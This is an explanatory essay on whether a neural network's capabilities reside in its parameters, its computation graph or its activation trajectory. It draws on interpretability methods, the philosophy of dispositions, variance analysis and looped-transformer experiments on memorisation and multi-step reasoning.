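# Where capability resides in a neural network: parameters, computation graph or trajectory through state space

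## What are the parameters, the computation graph and the trajectory of a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the network's outputs on example data, and they stay fixed afterwards. When the trained network receives an input, it carries out a long series of additions, multiplications and a few other operations, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. A description of a trained network can start from its parameters, its computation graph or a trajectory. The computation graph consists of the operations, their order and how often each one runs. A trajectory is the succession of activation states that one particular input produces.

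A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, rather than something it happened to do once. Asking where a capability resides means asking whether the parameters, the computation graph or the trajectory accounts for it. This is hard to answer because a network needs all three to produce any output.

An old way of computing square roots contains the same ingredients in miniature. To approximate √2, which is 1.41421356..., take a guess x and replace it with the average of x and 2/x:

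x → (x + 2/x)/2

If the guess x is too low, then 2/x is too high, and vice versa, so the true root lies between the two. Starting from x = 1, the rule gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216. The starting value is the input, the fixed numbers in the rule correspond to the parameters, and the number of repeats corresponds to the graph. The sequence of values, starting with 1, is the trajectory.

### From text to the next token

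Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lookup table, which is part of the parameters, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

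Inside a layer two components take turns. The attention component consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information to a token position from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers until some layer cancels it. At one token position, the work of layer l comes to

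hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds and fₗ is what the MLP adds. (This simplifies the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), mainly by leaving out a rescaling step.)

After the last layer, the unembedding converts the state into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from text to probabilities. To write a sentence, the software picks a token using the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run yields one token and, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, depends only on the weights and the text so far.

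### Notation

Call the input x, the parameters θ and the computation graph G. The output y is then a function of these:

y = F(x; θ, G)

For a plain transformer with N layers, G is the instruction to apply layers 1 through N in order, once each. The trajectory does not appear in the formula because x, θ and G already determine it. The input and the lookup table give the starting state h₀. G specifies which layer comes first and θ supplies that layer's weights, so h₁ can be calculated from h₀, then h₂ from h₁, and so on to the end. Changing the trajectory therefore requires changing x, θ or G, or interrupting the run and overwriting a state from outside.

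A trajectory does not determine the rule that produced it. The averaging rule and the rule x → x + 0.5 both take 1 to 1.5, so we could not tell from a recording of that one step which rule was used.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) define the graph's nodes as the states of each token at each stage, and its edges as the operations that carry information between states. For a text of 100 tokens, in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, they count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. A longer text makes the graph larger but adds no parameters, because the same weights are used at every position. Ferrando and colleagues instead treat computations as nodes and activations as edges. The mathematics is the same, but the difference can confuse a reader who moves between papers.

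### The layer trajectory and the token trajectory

For a language model, "trajectory" has two senses. The layer trajectory is the sequence of residual-stream states at one token position as it passes through the layers. In Gaperon, it consists of a starting vector and its 32 successors, all within a single forward pass. The token trajectory is the sequence of states at one layer from each generated token to the next, and it grows with every run.

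Each layer passes the whole vector to the next. From token to token, attention can draw on the states that earlier positions reached one layer below, but a result that first appears in the last layers can get back to the first layer only through the token the model emits. The square-root rule gives a rough picture of this. Three repeats in one go, with every digit kept, reach 1.414216. If a clerk instead does one repeat at a time, writes the result down to one decimal place, and starts the next repeat from the written number, the results are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4, and further repeats stay at 1.4.

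The token trajectory also depends on chance. Software often picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same x, θ and G can lead to different texts. These three determine the probabilities at each run, but they determine the text only if the random draws are also given or the software always picks the most likely token.

### Getting closer to √2

One application of the averaging rule to x = 1 gives 1.5. There are at least three ways to do better.

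| What changes | Result from x = 1 | Distance from √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of the averaging rule) | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| A better rule, one step | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| The averaging rule, two more repeats | 1.414216 | 0.000002 |
| The state set to 1.4 by hand, then one step of the averaging rule | 1.414286 | 0.00007 |

The better rule is x → x(x² + 6)/(3x² + 2). It may look like a change of operations as well as of numbers, but both rules fit a single template, a cubic divided by a quadratic:

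(px³ + qx² + rx + s)/(tx² + ux + v)

With 0, 1, 0, 2 on top and 0, 2, 0 below, the template is the averaging rule. With 1, 0, 6, 0 on top and 3, 0, 2 below, it is the better rule. The template is the same in both cases, so only the parameters differ. The two extra repeats triple the arithmetic without changing any coefficients.

Setting the state to 1.4 by hand changes neither the rule nor the number of steps, and it gives a much more accurate result than the better rule. But choosing 1.4 requires already knowing roughly where √2 lies. The coefficients of the better rule come from the equation x² = 2 and require no such knowledge. They also work from other starting points. From x = 2, the better rule gives 1.429 and the averaging rule gives 1.5. Adding a fixed amount to the state is less reliable. Adding 0.4 moves the state from 1 to 1.4, but if the start is 2, adding 0.4 and taking one averaging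 step gives 1.617, which is worse than adding nothing. Overwriting the state with 1.4 works from every start, though only because it discards the input.

### Interventions on real networks

Experimenters change θ by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained model on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and in GPT-3 there are 175 billion of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper kind, the low-rank update. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

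W = W₀ + BA

The width r of the thin matrices is the rank, and it limits the correction to r directions. Hu and colleagues give 12,288 as the full rank for GPT-3. A square matrix with sides of that length holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 correction to it needs 98,304. They cut the file that stores an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by applying rank-4 corrections to only two kinds of attention matrix, though the original model still has to be loaded alongside it. After training, one can add BA to W₀. The network then performs the same operations as before with different numbers, so a low-rank update is a change of parameters in the strict sense.

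Looping changes G but not θ. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) take a trained model, choose a block of consecutive layers from a to b, and apply it K times before running the remaining layers. In its simplest form, this adds (b − a + 1)(K − 1) layer applications. Effective depth is the number of layer applications a token passes through, counting repeats, so a 32-layer model with a four-layer block applied twice has an effective depth of 36. Skipping does the reverse by leaving out a layer, so the residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged. The square-root rule is too favourable an analogy for looping, because it uses the same coefficients at every step and keeps getting closer to the answer however often it repeats. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and was trained with each layer applied only once.

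The remaining interventions act on activations during a run. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what fails, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the term 2/x is deleted from the averaging rule, one step from 1 gives 0.5, which shows that the term matters but not what it was for.

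Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, is more selective. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the state at one layer and one token position. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" with the saved state in place of its own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying from a run that works into one that fails tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can do a job alone, because replacing the activation of just one changes nothing and the second test therefore misses both.

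A steering vector is a fixed vector d that the experimenter adds to the residual stream while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to compute d, which is to average the activations over prompts that express the wanted concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. This method also requires someone to know roughly where to steer the activations, because it needs examples in which the concept is already present.

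*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact difference between fine-tuning and steering. The paper studies models that generate images and video, but the algebra is general. If z is the input to a layer with weights W, then changing the weights by ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWz, which varies with the token and the prompt. A steering vector adds the same amount each time, though its effect on the network's final output can still differ between prompts because later layers mix it with whatever else is in the residual stream.

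### Training stages

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers usually train it further. Chen and colleagues note that the open models they work with have typically also gone through more text prediction, supervised fine-tuning and one or more rounds of training on preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the answers that people want, raising the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them (for example, by checking a mathematical result or predicting which of two replies a person would prefer), and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. Both stages normally change θ but not the layers or their order.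 A model that has learned to reason at length therefore has the same stack of layers as its base model, but it may write many more tokens per question and so run that stack many more times.

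## What would it mean to say that a capability is in one of them?

Suppose a base model fails at a kind of problem that it solves after reinforcement learning. Training may have created a capability, or it may have made the model use one that it already had. Test scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so we need to know what it means to have a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on the philosophy of human abilities and propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to try.

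### Trying and succeeding

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually answer any given question correctly, yet it has almost no abilities. The condition about trying excludes a different kind of accident. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without doing the addition. A wrong answer can also be misleading, because rewording the prompt or changing how tokens are picked can turn it into a right one.

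The full definition is that a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds at X, across questions, whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model is directed at X. These conditions include the prompt format, how text is split into tokens and how the next token is picked. The model itself is only its parameters, θ, and its architecture, G.

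A network need not have a will, so "trying" requires a test. The experimenter makes a change to the question that matters to X and checks that the output changes, then makes one that doesn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first check. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, since its answer may change even though the sum is the same. Neither check uses the right answer, so a model whose sums are always one too high passes both and counts as trying to add, but failing. To measure a capability, the evaluator discards the outputs that fail the checks and counts the successes among the rest.

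Harding and Sharadin distinguish how often a model tries a task from how often it succeeds when it tries, which raw scores combine. They suggest that solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, raises its chance of success once it tries. They think that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries. A model that refuses to write hate speech can usually still write it, and a little further fine-tuning or a suitable prompt brings the behaviour back.

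The definition has a problem if such training ever works perfectly. Suppose no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to conclude that training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin grant this and propose adding the condition that some action that would lead to success must be practically available to the model. They count an action as available to the extent that the model gives probability to texts that carry it out.

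The repair makes ability depend on what the experimenter may do to the model. If the experimenter may only write prompts, the perfectly trained model has lost the ability. If the experimenter may also add a steering vector, the model may have it still. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention: what evaluators hold fixed throughout belongs to the model, and what they vary belongs to the background conditions. They count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they add that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Latent capabilities, which ordinary prompting does not show but a small intervention brings out, fall right on this boundary. (Fan (2026), in *Learning to Access Computation*, a preprint with a small proof-of-concept experiment, proposes that networks should adapt which of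 their computations are accessible separately from which computations exist.)

### Abilities and their basis

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, with a stimulus (a blow) and a manifestation (breaking). The disposition's causal basis is whatever about the glass makes the blow lead to breaking, such as its microscopic structure. Philosophers call the basis categorical if they take it to be a property that is not itself a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's proposed definition of a causal basis as the property, or combination of properties, that together with the stimulus is a causally operative sufficient condition for the manifestation.

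*Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) holds that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from this basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. One argument for distinctness is that some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. If fragility were identical to each of these structures, the structures would be identical to each other, and they are not. David Armstrong held instead that fragility is whatever plays the causal role, which in a particular glass is its structure. Stephen Mumford took a middle position, in which each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis, although the general properties differ.

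"The weights have the ability to add" is a claim about the capability's basis, and "the ability is exercised in the run" is a claim about its manifestation. Both can be true, just as a glass can have a brittle structure and also be shattering. A model stored on a disk can add in the same sense that an untouched glass is fragile. The argument from different structures also has a parallel for networks. If two networks with different weights can both add, the ability to add is not identical to either set of weights.

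The definition makes it difficult to put the whole basis in the weights. The basis plus the stimulus must suffice for the manifestation, but a file of weights plus a prompt produces nothing until something applies the weights in a certain order. Strictly, the basis of a model's ability is θ and G together. We can still call the weights the basis if we hold the graph fixed, much as David Lewis held the laws of nature fixed when he claimed that two things with the same intrinsic properties have the same dispositions. In a world with other laws, an exact copy of a fragile glass might bounce. But looping layers in an experiment changes the graph, so we can't treat the graph as fixed there.

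A capability can be in both the weights and the run, so it is often unhelpful to ask which one it is in. It is better to ask which part of the capability's basis explains why one model succeeds and another fails, and whether an intervention on the run supplies something that the basis lacked.

### Four ways to test a location

A toy network receives a list of links, such as A→C, C→F and F→B, along with a starting letter, and must report the letter two links away. Its single layer leaves the input unchanged before training, and follows one link per application after training. Starting from A, the trained layer reaches C after one application and F, the correct answer, after two. In every question, the start, the first stop and the second stop are different letters.

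One way to locate the ability is ablation, which removes components to find which ones the network needs. If the ability disappears when a component is removed, the intact network depended on that component for the inputs tested. But ablation can also pick out components that aren't specific to the ability. Deleting the lookup table that turns letters into vectors ruins the network's answers on this task and would do the same on any other, so we learn little from it about following links in particular. Checking which other abilities fail helps identify such components. Like patching, ablating one component at a time can miss components that back each other up. Wang (2026), in *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks*, removed components singly and in pairs from small transformers and reports both such backup and components that matter more in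 combination than separately.

A transplant tests sufficiency. The experimenter moves a component, a weight change or an activation into a network that lacks the ability and checks whether the ability appears. A success shows that the transplant supplied what the recipient lacked, though the recipient may have supplied nearly everything else. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key that can open his front door loses that ability when someone replaces the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Likewise, the trained weights of the toy layer give C instead of F when moved into a network that applies its layer only once. A failed transplant may therefore show only that the recipient is incompatible with what was moved. A successful transplant can also supply an answer instead of an ability, as the overwritten guess did for √2. Copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower can make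 a model answer "Paris" without enabling it to say where anything else is. To rule this out, the experimenter has to check that the same transplant works on many questions with different answers.

An experimenter can also vary one thing while holding the rest fixed. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this because a computer can restore every weight exactly and run the same input again. The experiment measures the effect of that one change only at the values the experimenter chose for everything else. In the toy network, an experimenter could train the layer, apply it only once, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that training is irrelevant to the task.

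Another test is to find which vocabulary gives the shortest description of the ability, or of the change that produces it. "Apply the trained layer twice" is much shorter than a list of the weights of a network that gives the same answers in one application, which suggests that repetition is a natural way to describe what happens. But a short description may identify something without containing the information in it. A library's ten-character shelf mark can be enough to fetch an encyclopedia, but it doesn't contain the encyclopedia's text. Description length also depends on the language used. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed length, whatever the program, but that length can be larger than the difference being measured.

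### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Mutual manipulability, a standard account in the philosophy of neuroscience, combines some of these tests. Carl Craver proposed it in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, a component belongs to the mechanism for an activity if it is part of the thing that performs the activity, and if intervening on the part changes the activity of the whole and vice versa. Experimenters test this bottom-up by suppressing or stimulating the part and observing the whole, and top-down by setting the whole to work and observing the part.

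If we suspect that an attention head follows links, we would have bottom-up evidence if accuracy fell after we ablated the head. Top-down evidence would be that the head's activity differs between prompts that require following links and similar prompts that don't. Top-down evidence helps us assess the lookup table, which operates in much the same way whatever task the prompt sets.

Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that the account requires impossible experiments. An ideal intervention changes one variable independently of another, and nobody can change a whole independently of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich restated the account after this and related criticism, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, the revision avoids the objection only by turning the relation between part and whole into causal mediation,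 in which the part is a step on the way from cause to effect. That may be a loss for a general theory of mechanisms, but it matters little for a transformer, because activation patching already tests whether a component lies on the causal path from prompt to answer.

Weights fit the mutual manipulability account poorly. Changing the prompt doesn't change them, so they fail the top-down half of the test, however much the answer depends on them. A defender could reply that the working part is the layer in operation, whose output does change with the prompt. But then the component is an operation in the graph, the evidence for it comes from the trajectory, and the weights determine how the operation works. Mutual manipulability is useful for finding the working parts of a run, but it can't show that parameters are less important than activations, because it would give that result for any network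 whose weights stay fixed.

### Why the credit cannot be divided

If both the weights and the graph belong to the basis, it is tempting to ask how much each contributes. The toy network shows why there may be no answer. Here are its scores on questions that require two links:

| | Layer applied once | Layer applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | 0% | 0% |
| Trained weights | 0% | 100% |

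Training the weights adds nothing with only one application, and a second application adds nothing with untrained weights, but the two changes together add 100 points. The whole gain therefore appears with whichever change we make second. Averaging over the two orders gives each change 50 points, but any two causes that work only in combination would get the same even split, so we learn nothing about this network from it.

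Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), made the argument about genes and environments. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. He likewise saw no sense in dividing a person's height into inches from genes and inches from the environment.

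Geneticists had tried to get around this by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, how much with differences in environment, and how much with particular combinations of the two. Lewontin replied that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on who is in the population.

We can check this with the toy network. Take a large collection of copies, some with trained weights and some without, some applying the layer once and some twice, with the two properties independent of each other. The variance is the average squared distance of a copy's score from the mean score. Its standard division comes out as follows:

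| Copies with trained weights | Copies applying the layer twice | Variance from weights | Variance from depth | Variance from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Every row describes the same kind of network doing the same task, and only the mix of copies differs. That difference is enough to make either weights or depth look nine times as important as the other. The same effect could occur in a comparison of released language models, because the result depends on the range of sizes and depths that developers happened to build.

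A large share for one cause also doesn't show that changing the other would be useless. Lewontin points out that genes could account for all the variation in a trait within a population, and a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely. Otherwise, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Instead of shares, he wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The four scores above are the toy network's norm of reaction, and they contain all the information that the variance figures leave out.

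Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the line between statistical effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. This problem is serious in studies of people or crops but smaller for networks, because an experimenter can set the weights and the number of layer applications directly and measure the result for every combination.

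The effects of some causes simply add up. An experimenter can test whether this is true of two changes by taking the score with both, subtracting the score with each change alone, and adding back the score with neither. The toy network scores 100 with both changes and 0 otherwise, which gives 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100, so its entire gain comes from the interaction between them. If the result were near zero, the effects would add up, and the experimenter could fairly say how much each change contributed, at least between the settings tried.

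### The information cost of an intervention

Even when credit cannot be divided, we can estimate how much information an experimenter supplied by choosing an intervention. A simple method, though not an established measure, is to list before the experiment every intervention the experimenter might choose. If the list has 2ᵏ entries, choosing one supplies k bits.

A 32-layer model has 528 blocks of consecutive layers, counting single layers as blocks. If the experimenter may apply one block two, three, four or five times, there are 2,112 options, and 12 bits are enough to name any of them. Other interventions cost more:

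| Intervention | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Repeating one block in a 32-layer model, as above | 12 |
| A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 157 |
| A steering vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each | 65,536 |
| A rank-4 correction to one GPT-3 attention matrix, at 16 bits per number | 1.6 million |
| The 35-megabyte file for an adapted GPT-3 | 280 million |
| All of GPT-3's weights after full fine-tuning, in 350 gigabytes | 2.8 trillion |

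If k bits are enough to specify an intervention that produces a gain, choosing that intervention adds at most k bits of information, and everything else the gain required was already in the system.

Suppose that repeating a block takes a model from 50% to 80% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who wanted to lift a pure guesser to 80% by passing it hints would need at least

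1,000 × (1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 278 bits.

The experimenter's choice of block supplies 12 bits of information, too few to specify the answers, so most of the information behind the answers came from the model and the questions.

Twelve bits are enough to encode every answer on a test of 12 yes-or-no questions. If an experimenter tries 4,096 configurations that all guess at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A small gain on a short test may therefore come entirely from selecting the best-scoring configuration. The usual remedy is to choose the intervention on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

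The argument can show that a capability was already in the system, but not that it was already in the weights. When looping helps, the 12 bits direct existing weights through additional operations, and the argument does not determine how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from the additional operations. The system also includes everything that the list of options takes for granted. For example, one bit is enough to switch on a connection to a stronger model, and almost none of the resulting gain would come from the original network. The list must therefore contain only interventions that bring in no outside knowledge, or the count must include the contents of those that do.

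A more serious limit is that an intervention can add little information but require a lot of computing. The rules of chess fit on a few pages. Together with a short instruction to search every line of play to the end, they determine perfect chess, but no existing computer could finish the search. Measured in bits, perfect play was there from the start, yet a computer following that instruction cannot play perfectly in any sense that Harding and Sharadin would accept. Similarly, a brief command can make a program train against itself for a month, and few people would claim that the program had the resulting skill all along. An intervention that adds little information is good evidence of a latent capability only if it also adds little computing. Harding and Sharadin propose a related measure, the computing needed for fine-tuning, as a proxy for how hard a capability is to bring out.

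Finally, the figures are upper limits on how much information an intervention had to supply. A fully fine-tuned GPT-3 takes 2.8 trillion bits to store, but some shorter description of the change might have produced the same gain, and the low-rank update's file is already ten thousand times smaller. A successful intervention that takes few bits to describe therefore limits what the experimenter can have added, but if the description is long, it remains unclear how much of the capability was there before.

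## Which abilities grow with parameters and which with depth?

Adding layers to an ordinary transformer increases both its parameters and its effective depth, so we cannot tell which increase made the difference by comparing a small model with a large one. Looping the same layers increases only the effective depth. A network that applies two layers six times has the parameters of a 2-layer network and the effective depth of a 12-layer one.

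Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, write k⊗L for a block of k layers that the network applies L times. They compare each looped network with two networks that have no loop:

| Network | Separate layers | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2⊗1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2⊗6 | 2 | 12 |
| 12⊗1 | 12 | 12 |

The 2⊗1 and 2⊗6 networks have the same number of parameters, so if 2⊗6 does better, its extra depth is the reason. The 12⊗1 network does about as much computation as 2⊗6, so a difference between those two comes from 12⊗1 having more separate weights.

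However, these networks match only in amounts, such as the number of parameters. Experimenters train each network from scratch, with any loops already in place, so 2⊗6 and 2⊗1 end up with different weights as well as different graphs. The comparisons therefore show how many parameters and how much depth a network needs to learn an ability, but not how the same weights would behave in two different graphs.

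### Stored facts

To measure how much a network can memorise, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people. A random procedure chose each person's gender, birth date, city, university, major and employer. Nothing about a name hints at the rest, so a network can only get these details right by storing them. The number of possible combinations is

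2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

and the base-2 logarithm of this is 47.6, so each person's details amount to 47.6 bits.

The measure also counts partial knowledge. A person's city, one of 200, takes 7.6 bits to specify. A network that assigns all 200 the same probability has stored none of those bits, while one that assigns the right city a probability of one half is missing one bit and has stored 6.6. Adding up the stored bits over all details and people, with a smaller amount for the names, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter.

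Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters, some with one pass through the layers and some with four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 40 million parameters holds

40,000,000 × 2 = 80,000,000 bits,

or 10 megabytes, which is enough for about 1.7 million of these people. The sum extrapolates somewhat. Even the largest set of biographies contained only about 28 million bits, counting names, and a network of 14 million parameters could hold that much.

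As expected, looping adds no facts, since the choice of how many loops to run supplies only a few bits. The experiment also shows that looping doesn't help training store more in each weight, even though a 16-bit parameter could in principle hold eight times as much as these networks stored in each one.

Depth could still matter for retrieving stored facts. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained an 11-layer block, applied four or eight times, on similar biographies. After every loop, they tried to read each person's details from the residual stream using a tuned lens, a small trained correction that lets the network's unembedding decode an intermediate state. Because a lens might learn the answers itself, they trained it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35%, whom the network had memorised but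 the lens had never seen. For the remaining 5%, who were new to both, the lens did worse than guessing.

The facts became readable gradually, and later when the network had more of them to store. These are the numbers of loops it took to reach 95% of the final amount of readable information:

| People memorised | Network with 4 loops | Network with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
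| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Recalling a fact from a fuller memory does not necessarily take more computation. The 8-loop networks took nearly twice as many loops as the 4-loop networks to retrieve the same facts, so networks seem to spread retrieval over the loops available. Massoli and colleagues then trained networks to give the right answer after every loop instead of only the last, with a separate readout for each. In all eight configurations they tried, nearly everything was readable after the first loop. One pass through 11 layers was therefore enough for recall, and the delay came from how the networks had learned.

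### Tasks with many steps

The results are very different for tasks that require a series of operations. Saunshi and colleagues trained small transformers to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. A model that applied a single layer once never got a sum of 32 numbers right. A model trained to apply one layer twelve times in a row was right 99.6% of the time, and a model with twelve separate layers was right 100% of the time.

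The same pattern appeared on two other tasks, p-hop induction and a set of school-style arithmetic problems written in symbols. In p-hop induction, the network starts from the last letter of a sequence, finds an earlier occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this p times.

Zhu and colleagues used a harder task called Mano, a test of nested arithmetic with remainders. The expression "+ × 7 8 5" means (7 × 8) + 5 = 61, and since 61 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 23, the network must output 15 at once. Mano requires very little knowledge. The tables for adding, subtracting and multiplying have 1,587 entries in total, which take at most about 7,200 bits, as much as the details of 150 invented people. The hard part is applying the tables in the right order, up to 24 times in the hardest version.

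Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, repeated the Mano experiment with Mamba networks, which use no attention and instead carry a summary of fixed size from each token to the next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest version of each task:

| Task | Looped network | No loop, same parameters | Looped | No loop, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1⊗12 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
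| Adding 32 numbers | 3⊗4 | 60.7 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| p-hop with 32 hops | 1⊗6 | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Symbolic school problems | 1⊗8 | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Mano, transformer | 2⊗6 | 7.5 | 78.0 | 34.8 |
| Mano, transformer | 3⊗4 | 11.0 | 92.2 | 34.8 |
| Mano, transformer | 6⊗2 | 20.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 |
| Mano, Mamba | 4⊗6 | 7.50 | 99.35 | 37.45 |
| Mano, Mamba | 6⊗4 | 8.00 | 59.85 | 37.45 |
| Mano, Mamba | 12⊗2 | 22.70 | 38.40 | 37.45 |

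On addition, p-hop and the school problems, the extra separate weights gave almost no improvement. On Mano, they seem to have hurt performance. The 24-layer Mamba network scored 37.45%, while a 4-layer network applied six times scored 99.35%.

The 24-layer network could do the task, because copying the four trained layers into it six times would make it compute exactly what the looped network computes. In general, a kL⊗1 network contains every k⊗L network as a special case. So training failed to find a solution that existed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights leaves far fewer possibilities to search, which helps if the task consists of repeating the same operation. An unlooped network may have to learn that operation separately at each depth.

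The Mano table therefore contains two effects. Going from 4⊗1 to 4⊗6 adds depth, without which the network's accuracy is close to chance (one in 23, or 4.3%). Going from 24⊗1 to 4⊗6 leaves depth unchanged, and the improvement comes from easier learning. The size of this second effect probably depends on training details. Zhu and colleagues gave each Mano network a limited number of training steps and reported the best of three runs. Fewer separate layers were not always better, since their 3⊗4 transformer beat the 2⊗6 one.

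### What can a network of fixed depth compute?

There are also mathematical reasons to expect depth to matter. A longer version of the link-following task might have the links A→C, C→F, F→B, B→H, H→E, E→D, D→G and G→I. The network receives them in scrambled order and must output the letter eight links from A.

One method gives every letter a pointer, which starts as that letter's link. Each round replaces every letter's pointer with the pointer of the letter it points to.

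| Round | A points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | This is the given link |
| 1 | F | C pointed to F |
| 2 | H | F pointed to H after round 1 |
| 3 | I | H pointed to I after round 2 |

The distance doubles each time because all the other letters update their pointers too. Three rounds cover 8 links, 10 cover 1,024, and 20 cover about a million. Every round applies the same rule, so a looped network can reuse one set of weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which some links are in the prompt and the others are in the weights. They show that a single layer can determine which points are reachable from which if it is looped a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the longest route. Their proof requires attention that looks both forwards and backwards, vectors with twice as many entries as there are points, and a threshold operation, so it does not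 apply directly to ordinary language models.

A model can also follow the chain by writing out each item in turn: C, F, B, H, E, D, G, I. Each token requires only one lookup, so this works at a fixed depth, but a chain of 1,024 links takes 1,024 tokens. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a suitable looped model can simulate T written steps with T loops.

Without loops or written steps, a network with room for three rounds of pointer-copying can follow 8 links but not 16. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer method could handle chains of every length at one fixed depth. It shows that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input length. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, if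 each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on and a simple rule generates the circuit for every input length.

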